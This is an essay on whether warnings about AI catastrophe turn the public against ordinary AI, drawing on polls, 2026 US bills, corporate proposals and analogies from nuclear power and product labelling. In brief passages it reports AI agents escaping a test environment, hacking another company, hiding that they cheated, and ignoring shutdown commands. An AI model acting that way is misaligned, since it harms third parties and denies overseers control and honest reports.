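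The favourable text provides better evidence that people group different kinds of AI together. It discussed energy savings in buildings, but it raised people's interest in paying for a chatbot by 8 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people see very different technologies as one category called "AI." But interest in paying was one of many outcomes they tested, and the text did not increase plans to use chatbots, so the finding needs replicating.

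### Petitions and tests of campaign messages

Alarming people about AI does not necessarily make them want to ban it. In an experiment with 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed people political narratives about AI's economic effects and gave them petitions on Change.org. The narratives changed which policies people preferred, but made them less willing to take action and less supportive of the more extreme petitions. A warning of extinction might affect people differently, since these narratives were about economic effects.

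Campaigners have also found extinction a hard message to use. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), written by staff of advocacy organisations, reports a message test with 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children were the most effective. This suggests that warnings of extinction alone would not lead many people to campaign against AI, although people unmoved by a campaign could still stop using a product.

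Combining current harms and catastrophic risks in one message may work better than raising either alone. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which participants listened to messages and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. Conservative and liberal men and women responded well to a case for safety rules that began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and only then turned to catastrophe.

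This sequence might cause more spillover than a warning about extinction alone, because it connects familiar chatbots to the catastrophe people fear. But this is speculation. The focus groups had no comparison group, and someone can support safety rules without opposing AI. People who want tighter rules may even feel more comfortable using AI once those rules are in place.

### What a decisive experiment would measure

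A better experiment would use the two-group design from the first section, with a warning of AI catastrophe as the message. Researchers would ask participants about systems that resemble the feared one to different degrees: a more powerful general model, today's chatbots, and a small program that reads X-rays.

The choice of systems matters because some loss of support might reflect justified concern. Someone who believes leading AI companies are building something lethal has a reason to cancel a subscription that helps pay for it, but not to refuse an X-ray program from a company that makes nothing else. If approval of that program also fell, that would be good evidence of indiscriminate backlash.

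A third group could read the warning with a truthful explanation that the X-ray program performs one narrow task and cannot develop into the feared system. Longoni and colleagues found that a similar statement stopped people from generalising from one benefits algorithm to another. Such an explanation might also stop a fear of extinction from spreading, or the fear might be too strong for it to have much effect.

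The study would need to be large. Suppose the warning raises belief in catastrophe by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, as in Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment, and approval of ordinary AI falls by 0.4 points for each point of that rise. Approval would then fall by 0.1 points. If approval ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the study would need about 16 × (1 / 0.1)², or 1,600, people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

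Researchers should also observe behaviour. They could offer participants a choice between AI and human help with a paid task, and ask permission to record how often they use chatbots over the following month. To measure political effects, they could let people sign either a petition to restrict only the most powerful systems or a broader one that would also ban AI from schools and hospitals. If a warning increased signatures only on the narrower petition, it would have made people more cautious about the AI it described without turning them against other AI.

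## Political opposition to AI and the part played by catastrophic-risk warnings

The experiments do not settle whether warnings of catastrophe turn people against ordinary AI. American politics in 2025 and 2026 offers some evidence, though it is less controlled. Opposition to AI gained influence in Congress, and some of the politicians leading it quoted warnings about human extinction. But the public heard those warnings while also getting used to chatbots, worrying about jobs and paying more for electricity, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the opposition.

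### The argument that warnings will backfire

People use the word "AI" for the systems that some warn may kill everyone, but also for spam filters and programs that read mammograms. Critics of catastrophic-risk warnings expect voters who hear them to fear anything called AI. Opponents of any AI project could then use that fear, and politicians might respond with rules that also stop harmless systems, including some that would have saved lives.

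In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths. He blamed the precautionary principle for the failure to build nuclear power on a large scale, which he called perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast in January 2026 that respected people had done "a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world. He thought these stories were scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful.

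David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "fear-mongering" and said it was chiefly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation. Andreessen and Huang profit from AI's growth, which doesn't make them wrong, but a similar worry carries more weight from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate about AI catastrophe. In a 2023 interview with the British website UnHerd, he said that fear of AI might go too far and that it would be a tragedy if people never developed advanced AI.

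The comparison with nuclear power is weaker than it looks. The bomb was mainly a background cause of opposition to reactors, and few people used a reactor directly, whereas anyone can try a chatbot and compare the warnings with their own experience.

### The case for warning anyway

Defenders of the warnings reply that people had plenty of reasons to dislike AI even without them. Parents worry about what chatbots tell their children, workers worry about their jobs, and nearly everyone has seen a fake picture made with AI. If these worries drive the opposition, AI companies would gain little by keeping quiet about the risk of extinction.

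Staying silent about risks could also damage public trust. British ministers lost trust in the 1990s when their assurances that beef was safe proved wrong. An AI company that privately feared losing control of its systems and said nothing would risk the same after an accident or a leak. This argument depends on the danger being real, and it supports only accurate warnings.

A warning about a specific danger can also lead to a rule limited to that danger. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a commentator who wrote that almost everyone signing it wanted "better chatbots and doctors and science," but did not want superintelligence in 2027.

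SB 53, California's September 2025 law on catastrophic risks from AI, shows that a legislature can respond to such warnings narrowly, though other legislatures might be less careful. The law covers only companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its stricter duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A hospital's X-ray program falls far below the computing threshold.

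### The reasons people give

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed almost level, at 50% in June 2025. Between the first two surveys, many people tried ChatGPT for the first time, and prominent scientists and executives signed two widely reported statements, one calling for a pause and the other warning of extinction. The figures don't show how much the warnings or the product contributed to the rise. But the warnings continued for the next two years and concern didn't rise further, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each new warning adds to a growing backlash.

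In its 2025 survey, Pew also asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, given by 27% of them, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. Another 18% mentioned false or unreliable information. Some brought up losing control of AI, but it was not the leading concern. This agrees with the campaigners' message test in the previous section, in which messages about jobs and children moved people more than messages about extinction.

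A German telephone survey of 1,506 people had asked a similar question in late June 2023, only four weeks after the extinction statement. It asked those who saw AI as a risk to say why. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) groups the answers into five themes: jobs; loss of control; misuse and weak regulation; data and misinformation; and uncertainty about AI's effects on society. Only loss of control resembles the warnings of catastrophe, and that theme also includes people's fears for their own freedom and autonomy.

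People don't always know where their fears come from. Few of the Americans who associated nuclear waste with death and danger mentioned the bomb, though it may have shaped what they imagined. Warnings of extinction could similarly have made people quicker to believe that AI will harm their children. The answers therefore suggest that most opponents aren't consciously worried about extinction, but they can't rule out an indirect effect of the warnings.

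Other polls show that people are cautious about AI, but not why. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In October 2026, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, reported that most adults thought AI was developing too fast. People who are worried about their jobs could give the same answers as people who are worried about humanity's survival.

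### Medicine, policing and war

Opposition to AI depends on how it is used. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that support varies a great deal between uses. People tend to favour AI that extends human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to doubt AI that replaces human judgement or threatens their rights, as in surveillance.

Pew's 2025 survey found equally large differences in support for different uses of AI, though the pattern was not exactly the same. Three-quarters of Americans thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, 66% in developing medicines and 61% in identifying criminal suspects. But 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. People seem to judge each use by whether a machine is suited to the job, much as they did with drones. The nine-country survey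 of military AI found similar distinctions even among uses in war.

Biały and colleagues note that almost none of the studies they reviewed dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and only about one in eight used a survey experiment. The literature therefore offers good evidence that people distinguish between uses of AI, but little on whether warnings about a far more powerful system make them distinguish less.

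A newer experiment found a preference that did not vary with how AI was used. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

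Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win, about four times the effect of either other feature. In pairs that differed on this point, people would have picked the safety-first proposal roughly 60% of the time. The preference was about as strong for office software as for weapons. It was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

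Respondents may have been reacting to specific risks rather than showing a general suspicion of AI, although their answers look like the latter. Before judging each use, they read about its risks, including job losses and surveillance, so they had a separate reason for caution each time. They were also choosing between kinds of regulation, and none of the options was a ban. On other questions, their answers varied by use. They preferred government control in policing and war but had no clear preference in the workplace, and they wanted international rules most for military AI.

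Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who considered AI risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly. This fits the view that warnings affect policy preferences, but the researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, and the same people may be more cautious in general.

### Opposition to data centres

The most effective opposition to AI so far has been local. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for Project Blue, a huge data centre complex, after residents objected to how much water and electricity it would use in the desert. Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security company, counted $64 billion worth of American data centres that developers had to delay or abandon amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Opponents most often complained about electricity bills, water, noise and property values.

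People could make all of these complaints about a data centre that had nothing to do with AI, and some have a solid basis. PJM runs the electricity grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C., and pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor calculated that data centres added $9.3 billion to these payments for 2025–26, bringing the total to $14.7 billion, which customers ultimately pay. The local opposition is therefore weak evidence that fear of extinction has spread, because it is mostly a dispute over who bears the burdens of a large building.

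The two kinds of concern merged in Congress. On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, discusses the proposal in the context of an energy crisis. But the findings in a draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) also quote the 2023 letter calling for a pause and a later call by scientists to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

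The sponsors also quoted AI executives. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Neither statement was about data centres, but the sponsors used both to justify a measure that would also limit the computing power available for medical software and online tutoring.

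This is the best evidence for the backlash argument, because it documents how warnings about a future system led to a broad restriction. It doesn't show that the warnings were necessary, since Sanders has long attacked the wealth and power of technology companies, and electricity prices gave him another reason to act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that he and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, had found common cause against data centres, which suggests that the issue appeals to people with very different views.

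The American libertarian magazine Reason (2026) objected that a freeze on data centers would also hurt ordinary Americans, because AI companies make money by offering people services worth more than their price. This is a fair description of the harm, but training the most powerful models takes enormous numbers of chips, so people who fear those models have a real reason to limit data centers. The moratorium is a blunt response to that fear, because the same data center can also serve a hospital.

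### What the Sanders and Casar bill would ban

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill clearly grew out of catastrophic-risk warnings. Sanders called AI an existential threat to humanity when he introduced it, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he feared an event on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that one of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of current development.

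The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, ban any system with a listed "superintelligence precursor characteristic," and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

The bill's sponsors may have changed its definition of superintelligence during drafting. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Three weeks later, Cappelletti and Roll Call both described the first test as exceeding human ability, with no mention of matching it. The difference matters because a chatbot could match an average office worker at many tasks much more easily than it could surpass people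 in general.

The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one precursor trait. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six of these traits, which "could lead to" superintelligence. The table compares five of them with what existing AI can do.

| Listed trait | Evidence from existing AI |
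|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Anthropic reports that AI is already speeding up its development of AI |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | In 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a model because it could not rule this out |
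| Deceiving humans | The same OpenAI agents tried to hide that they were cheating |
| Modifying its own functions | Depends on how a court would read the phrase |

The first trait alone probably covers the leading models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, although they cannot yet design a successor without people. Lawyers could argue over whether this "greatly" accelerates research. But Reason points out that the word applies only to acceleration, and that the sponsors said in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI." By that description, the bill would outlaw products already on sale.

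Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. He is right about specialised programs such as spam filters and software that only looks for tumours on X-rays, which have none of the traits in the table. But a researcher who uses a leading general model to search for new drugs, or a student who uses it to practise French, could lose access to it. Reason's argument therefore holds for the most capable general models, but not for all of today's AI.

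The sponsors may have expected companies to change existing models instead of scrapping them. In their summary, the new department supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands. Removing the ability to help with AI research would be difficult, because a model that writes good software for a bank can also write software for AI research. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that they apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

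The bill is broad, but that doesn't make it indiscriminate backlash in the sense used here. A power station and a bomb are separate objects, but one AI model can write a poem, help a chemist and speed up the research that the sponsors fear. Someone who believes this research could end in catastrophe is justified in worrying about the model, whatever most customers use it for. The bill's weakness is that it bans any model that has a listed ability, regardless of how strong the ability is or whether safeguards control it.

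Many people who take the risk seriously did not support the ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had called for an AI agency in Senate testimony, wrote that the country might need a temporary pause but a permanent ban went too far (Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach." ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank with funding from technology companies, also opposed the ban, arguing that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families.

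### Narrower proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that British lawmakers had a bill similar to Sanders and Casar's proposed ban. But other politicians and one AI company's chief executive drew different conclusions from warnings about powerful AI.

| Proposal | Whom or what it covers | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
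| Data centre moratorium (March 2026) | New AI data centres | Halts construction until Congress passes a safety law |
| Sanders and Casar bill (September 2026) | Superintelligence, systems with a precursor trait, other advanced AI | Bans the first two and pauses the third |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (September 2026) | Organisations that use AI agents | Voluntary guidelines |
| Amodei's plan (November 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models | Compulsory testing and limits on the pace of development |

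Representatives from both parties proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act on the same day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask a federal standards agency to publish advice on using AI agents safely. A 2025 Senate bill defined superintelligence more tightly, as AI that combines superhuman performance across many fields with the ability to operate independently for long periods, according to Congress Docket.

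Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable." He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. He also wants a legal limit on how fast AI can be used to build better AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already has a 14-day version of this wait.

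Amodei's plan would hardly affect a company that sells scheduling software or reads X-rays with a small model of its own, so it is an example of the precise rule that defenders of warnings say is possible. But his own company, Anthropic, would be subject to the plan and might gain from it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic, and Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that a company shapes rules to serve its own interests.

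Some of this suspicion also comes from critics who want more regulation than Sacks does. After Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

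The plan's effect on competition is less clear than Sacks implies. Large companies can afford evaluators more easily than small ones, and a mandatory wait could protect whoever is ahead. But the speed limit would apply first to the leading companies, including Anthropic, while a rival still catching up might not have to wait. Companies too small to work at the frontier would be exempt. A self-interested motive would be a good reason to let someone else write the details, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

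Sacks's charge is also hard to reconcile with the claim that warnings turn the public against all AI. If Anthropic is using fear to obtain rules that suit it, a broad backlash would defeat the purpose. The data centre bill suggests that a company cannot always control how others use its warnings. Sanders quoted Amodei in support of a freeze that would restrict Anthropic along with everyone else.

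Politicians can also narrow their aims. In November Casar told an interviewer that his priority for the new Congress, which Democrats will control from January, was a "skinny bill" to ban AI that improves itself without limit. He said some Republicans might support it. Amodei's speed limit has a similar target, but he wants to delay such AI rather than ban it.

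## Communication that keeps harmful and beneficial uses apart

People who warn about a technology can choose their wording, but Sanders's use of Amodei's words suggests that they can't control what others do with the warning. Researchers have tested several ways of discussing a harmful use without turning people against a beneficial one. In the first section's terms, a message can limit spillover by keeping the harmful use from coming to mind, or by giving people a reason to think they can infer little from it about the beneficial use. Few of these tests measured spillover itself, so some of the best evidence comes from related problems, such as how a scandal at one company affects its rivals.

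### A new name

Hospitals dropped "nuclear" from the name of MRI without testing whether the word mattered. The experiments on drones found that the name had almost no effect on support. In an online experiment, researchers described nuclear power to about 1,630 American Democrats and Republicans as either "nuclear" or "atomic" energy, then asked them to rate it on scales such as unsafe to safe and dirty to clean. The word made no significant difference to these ratings, but people who read "atomic" reported less trust in scientists, averaging 5.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.43 for "nuclear."

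The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar term may have felt like an attempt to mislead, which is plausible, but they didn't ask participants about it. Also, 925 people read "atomic" and 709 read "nuclear," a split that assigning people by coin toss would almost never produce. Unless the researchers intended unequal groups, something other than chance may have affected who read which word, and the groups may have differed in trust before reading either word.

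"Atomic" is a strange choice for avoiding associations with the bomb, because people have called the weapon an atomic bomb since 1945. Biten Butorac, Nicoli and Lalli (2026), in *Unpacking public support for nuclear energy*, ran a better test of renaming within a larger European survey. They asked some people about "nuclear fusion" and others about "fusion," and found no significant difference in support.

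Hiding the name altogether did increase nuclear power's share in the experiment by Abdulla and colleagues, but only because those respondents didn't know which source they were choosing, and an honest campaign couldn't hide that from people.

### What scientists think

The online experiment also tested whether people would follow expert opinion. Some participants guessed what percentage of scientists supported expanding nuclear power, saw the figure from a survey of American scientists (65%), and guessed again. Others did the same with figures for their own political party or the opposing one. Seeing the scientists' figure raised people's estimates by about nine percentage points more than seeing a party's figure did.

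It is much less clear that the message improved attitudes to nuclear power. One analysis linked bigger increases in the estimates to more favorable attitudes, but another linked the increase that the message caused to less favorable ones. Everyone saw a figure for some group, so the experiment can't show how people would have answered without any message.

Other research suggests that the benefit is small at most. Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. Messages about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by about 0.55 standard deviations, but moved people's own beliefs towards the scientists' by only about 0.12 standard deviations.

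The nuclear message was also weak because only 65% of scientists supported expansion, which is hardly a consensus, and because the message didn't mention weapons. Someone who worries that reactors produce plutonium would learn only that most scientists favour more reactors, perhaps for reasons unrelated to that worry.

### Fusion, where the difference is real

Fusion differs from the process in existing nuclear power stations in more than name. Those stations split heavy atoms, which is called fission, while a fusion plant would join light ones. A fusion plant could not melt down and should produce less long-lived waste. If people judge technologies by their properties, fusion should escape some of the fear attached to fission.

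Biten Butorac and colleagues tested this with a conjoint experiment, which measures how much each feature of a proposal matters to people. In spring 2025 the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,500 people in each of six countries: France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. A random half considered plans for fusion plants, and the other half plans for new kinds of fission plant.

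Each plan had nine features, including the price of its electricity, its distance from the respondent's home, the source of its fuel and who monitored its safety. A computer set the value of each feature at random, with 7,776 possible plans for each technology. Respondents saw two plans side by side, chose one and rated both, then repeated the task twice with new plans.

Because the features varied independently, researchers could isolate the effect of each one. Suppose respondents chose 56% of the plans with cheap electricity and 44% of those with expensive electricity. The other features would be about the same in both sets on average, so cheap electricity would have raised a plan's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points. (These percentages are invented.)

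Excluding neutral ratings, 73.5% of the ratings of fusion plans were favourable, compared with 71.5% for fission. The gap was clear in Germany and Italy but small or absent in France, Poland and the United Kingdom. The price of electricity affected people's choice of plan more than any other feature.

The gap may be small partly because many respondents didn't know how fusion differs from fission. About 27% were unaware that the two differed, and another 44% knew that they did but couldn't explain how. The introductions to the two sets of plans were nearly identical and didn't explain the difference. Support for fusion plans was about 32 points higher among people who claimed a technical understanding than among those unaware of any difference. Biten Butorac and colleagues therefore recommend educational campaigns, but people who like new technology may be more likely both to support fusion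 and to have read about it. Explaining the difference to a random half of respondents would show whether learning it changes their support.

Support for fusion was also up to 12.5 points lower among those most worried about military uses of fusion research. This too is a correlation. The worry has some basis, since hydrogen bombs use fusion and the National Ignition Facility, an American laser fusion laboratory, exists mainly to help maintain the country's nuclear weapons. A campaigner could truthfully say that a fusion power station can't explode like a bomb, but not that fusion research has nothing to do with weapons.

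### Labels

Food companies have often feared that a compulsory label would act as a warning. In July 2016, Vermont became the only American state to require labels on genetically modified food, which allowed a rare test of that fear. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared surveys of 7,871 people in Vermont and the rest of the country, taken before and after the change. On the surveys' five-point scale, higher numbers mean more opposition or concern.

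| | Before labels | After labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 3.85 | 3.62 | −0.24 |
| Rest of the United States | 3.23 | 3.27 | +0.04 |
| Difference | 0.63 | 0.34 | −0.28 |

The calculation assumes that, without the labels, opposition in Vermont would have changed by the same amount as in the rest of the country, which implies that the labels lowered it by 0.28 points, or about 7%. Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure of a 19% reduction comes from a version that lets Vermont and the rest of the country follow separate trends, which gives a fall of 0.59 points. They divided this fall by Vermont's estimated level of opposition after labelling. Dividing it by the estimated level without labels gives 16%.

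The individual surveys give reason to doubt that the labels reduced opposition for long. Average opposition in Vermont was 3.74 in March 2014, rose to 4.01 in March 2016, just before the labels appeared, and fell to 3.47 that November. By March 2017 it was back to 3.72. A federal law overrode Vermont's labeling law within a month of its taking effect, although labels stayed on many packages for longer. The two sets of surveys also used different questions. Vermonters said whether they opposed genetically modified ingredients, while other Americans said how worried they were about the health risk.

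The data are therefore much stronger evidence that labels caused no backlash than that they permanently reduced opposition. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give shoppers a sense of control. That would fit the research on dread, which finds that people fear a hazard more when they can't avoid it. Lusk also told Wallheimer, a writer for Purdue University, that shoppers who see the label on a brand they trust may decide the ingredients are acceptable.

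### Denying a connection

A company with a harmless product may want to announce that it has nothing to do with someone else's harmful one. Marketing researchers have studied a similar problem, where a scandal at one brand threatens its competitors. Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?*, ran three experiments on when this happens. They explain it with the two conditions from the first section. As Arway (2019) summarises in *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects*, people have to think of the competitor, and the scandal has to seem informative about it.

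The competitor's denial improved people's opinion of it if the scandal had already led them to suspect it. Otherwise the denial backfired, presumably because it suggested a connection they had not made. Similarly, a hospital that announces, unprompted, that its X-ray software is unrelated to autonomous weapons could worry patients who had never connected the two, but it should answer patients who are already asking.

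Scandals spread between brands in real markets. The American Marketing Association's *Brands may suffer impact from rivals bad press* (2017) describes a study of car recalls in which a 1% increase in concerns about a rival's model cost a car maker about $3.8 million in monthly sales. The damage was most likely to spread between brands from the same country. Chang and Rim's *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover* (2026) reports two experiments in which a crisis damaged other companies when people blamed an industry-wide problem. Learning that similar crises were common increased the damage to other companies, while learning that the company at fault had a history of crises reduced it.

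These findings suggest that a company should explain how it differs instead of only denying guilt. Anastasiya Zavyalova, who led a study of toy recalls, gives similar advice in *Corporate wrongdoers should stick to the facts in post-crisis message* (2012). She recommends that companies tainted by association draw attention to their differences from the rest of the industry, and that companies at fault explain what they are doing about the problem.

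Even a good explanation may not work. In *Scandal Spillover and Company Response Strategies*, Breberina and Radulova ran an experiment on a sportswear scandal and tested three kinds of response by competitors. None repaired the damage, and companies with strong reputations suffered especially badly.

Denial is riskier still for a company with some connection to the harm. In four experiments reported in *Brands in Crises*, Uzunogullari (2024) found that people thought less of a brand that denied responsibility, even when its supplier was at fault, and considered the denial immoral. An AI company whose model helps select bombing targets is more like that brand than like an innocent competitor, so it would probably gain little by saying that the army chose the targets.

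### Inspections

A government can back up its promise that its reactors are peaceful by letting outsiders check. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and accept its inspections, which the agency calls safeguards.

Much of a nuclear inspector's work resembles auditing a warehouse. If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of material, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg, it should have 1,050 kg left. Inspectors check the plant's records against their own counts and measurements. If they find only 1,045 kg, they have to establish whether the 5 kg difference is due to measurement error or theft. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. They also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further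 than its owners admit.

The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. At an ordinary power station, inspectors can check for losses on that scale by counting the fuel bundles, because these are large and sealed. A spent bundle from a common type of reactor contains 4 or 5 kg of plutonium, so a government would need to remove about two. Each weighs over half a tonne and is dangerously radioactive.

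A reprocessing plant is harder to check because it dissolves the fuel. If a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors reduce this problem by measuring more often and monitoring the plant continuously, but they can't eliminate it.

Inspections can therefore reassure someone who fears that a government is secretly taking fuel from a declared power station, but they offer less reassurance about secret sites. Iraq hid much of its weapons programme from inspectors before the 1991 Gulf War. The agency has since gained wider inspection powers in countries that agree to them.

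Inspectors can't stop a government from later deciding to build a bomb. North Korea expelled them in 2002, then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Inspections are voluntary and limited in the United States and the other countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and they wouldn't show much there because these countries already have bombs.

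Little is known about whether inspections reassure the public. In the European conjoint experiment, respondents strongly disliked leaving the monitoring of a plant's safety to a private company, but did not significantly prefer an international body such as the IAEA to a national agency. However, safety monitoring aims to prevent accidents, whereas safeguards detect the diversion of material to weapons. A person could trust the national regulator to prevent a leak and still want international inspectors to check that no plutonium is diverted.

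### Arguments that survive a reply

Most of these experiments gave people one message and then asked for their opinion, but outside a laboratory people usually hear a reply as well. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025), a study of American support for using nuclear weapons in a war, Scott Sagan of Stanford University and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth College paired arguments for using the weapons with arguments against.

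CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from Sagan's research centre at Stanford, describes three qualities of an effective message: it raises a point people haven't already considered, they think the point is relevant to the situation, and it still persuades them after they hear the other side. Counterarguments cancelled most of the effect of most messages, except for a warning that American use of nuclear weapons would set a precedent and encourage other countries to use them against America or its allies. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

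Sagan and Valentino studied opinions about weapons, not reactors, so a power company can't use the precedent argument. But their method is a useful test for any message that tries to separate two uses. "Nuclear power has nothing to do with nuclear weapons" fails as soon as an opponent mentions plutonium. "Reactor fuel can't explode like a bomb, and inspectors check where the plutonium goes" already includes the opponent's best point, so it should hold up better, though nobody has shown that it does. In the irradiated pork auctions, the favourable text did not hold up against the unfavourable one, even though major health organisations supported it.

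### Two warnings about AI

The same findings can guide the wording of a warning about AI. Both examples below are invented.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Broad | AI could kill everyone on Earth. Governments must stop it before it is too late. |
| Specific | Several companies are building AI systems that can do AI research with little human help. Such systems could improve faster than people can check them, and people might lose control of them. Governments should limit this research until independent tests show that it is safe. Programs built for one job, such as finding tumours on X-rays, can't do this and don't need the same limits. |

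The broad version leaves readers to decide what "AI" and "it" mean, and some may think of the software at their hospital. The specific version names the system, its dangerous ability and a use the speaker is not referring to. In the drone-name experiment, the drone's purpose affected support far more than its name did, so describing what the feared system does is probably more useful than replacing the word "AI."

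The last sentence of the specific version also gives a reason for the exception instead of just reassuring readers. Longoni and colleagues found that people mostly stopped generalising from one state's benefits algorithm to another's when they read that the two had little in common. But Roehm and Tybout's results suggest that the sentence might lead readers to connect X-ray software with human extinction when they never had before. A speaker could leave the sentence out of a short speech but include it in a proposed law, where a vague definition could affect hospitals.

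The words "several companies" also make the danger sound common to the industry. If warnings about AI work like the company crises that Chang and Rim studied, the phrase could increase fear of other companies' chatbots. It should stay anyway, because several companies are trying to automate AI research.

The specific version exempts only programs built for one job, so an opponent couldn't refute it by pointing out that general-purpose models can help with AI research too. That objection would be correct if the version had also exempted "chatbots and office assistants."

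These two warnings are untested. An experiment should include a third version, without the final sentence, to show whether naming the harmless use protects it or draws suspicion to it. It should also measure how much each version raises concern about the dangerous system, because a warning that avoids spillover only by persuading nobody would be of little use to campaigners.

### When separation would mislead

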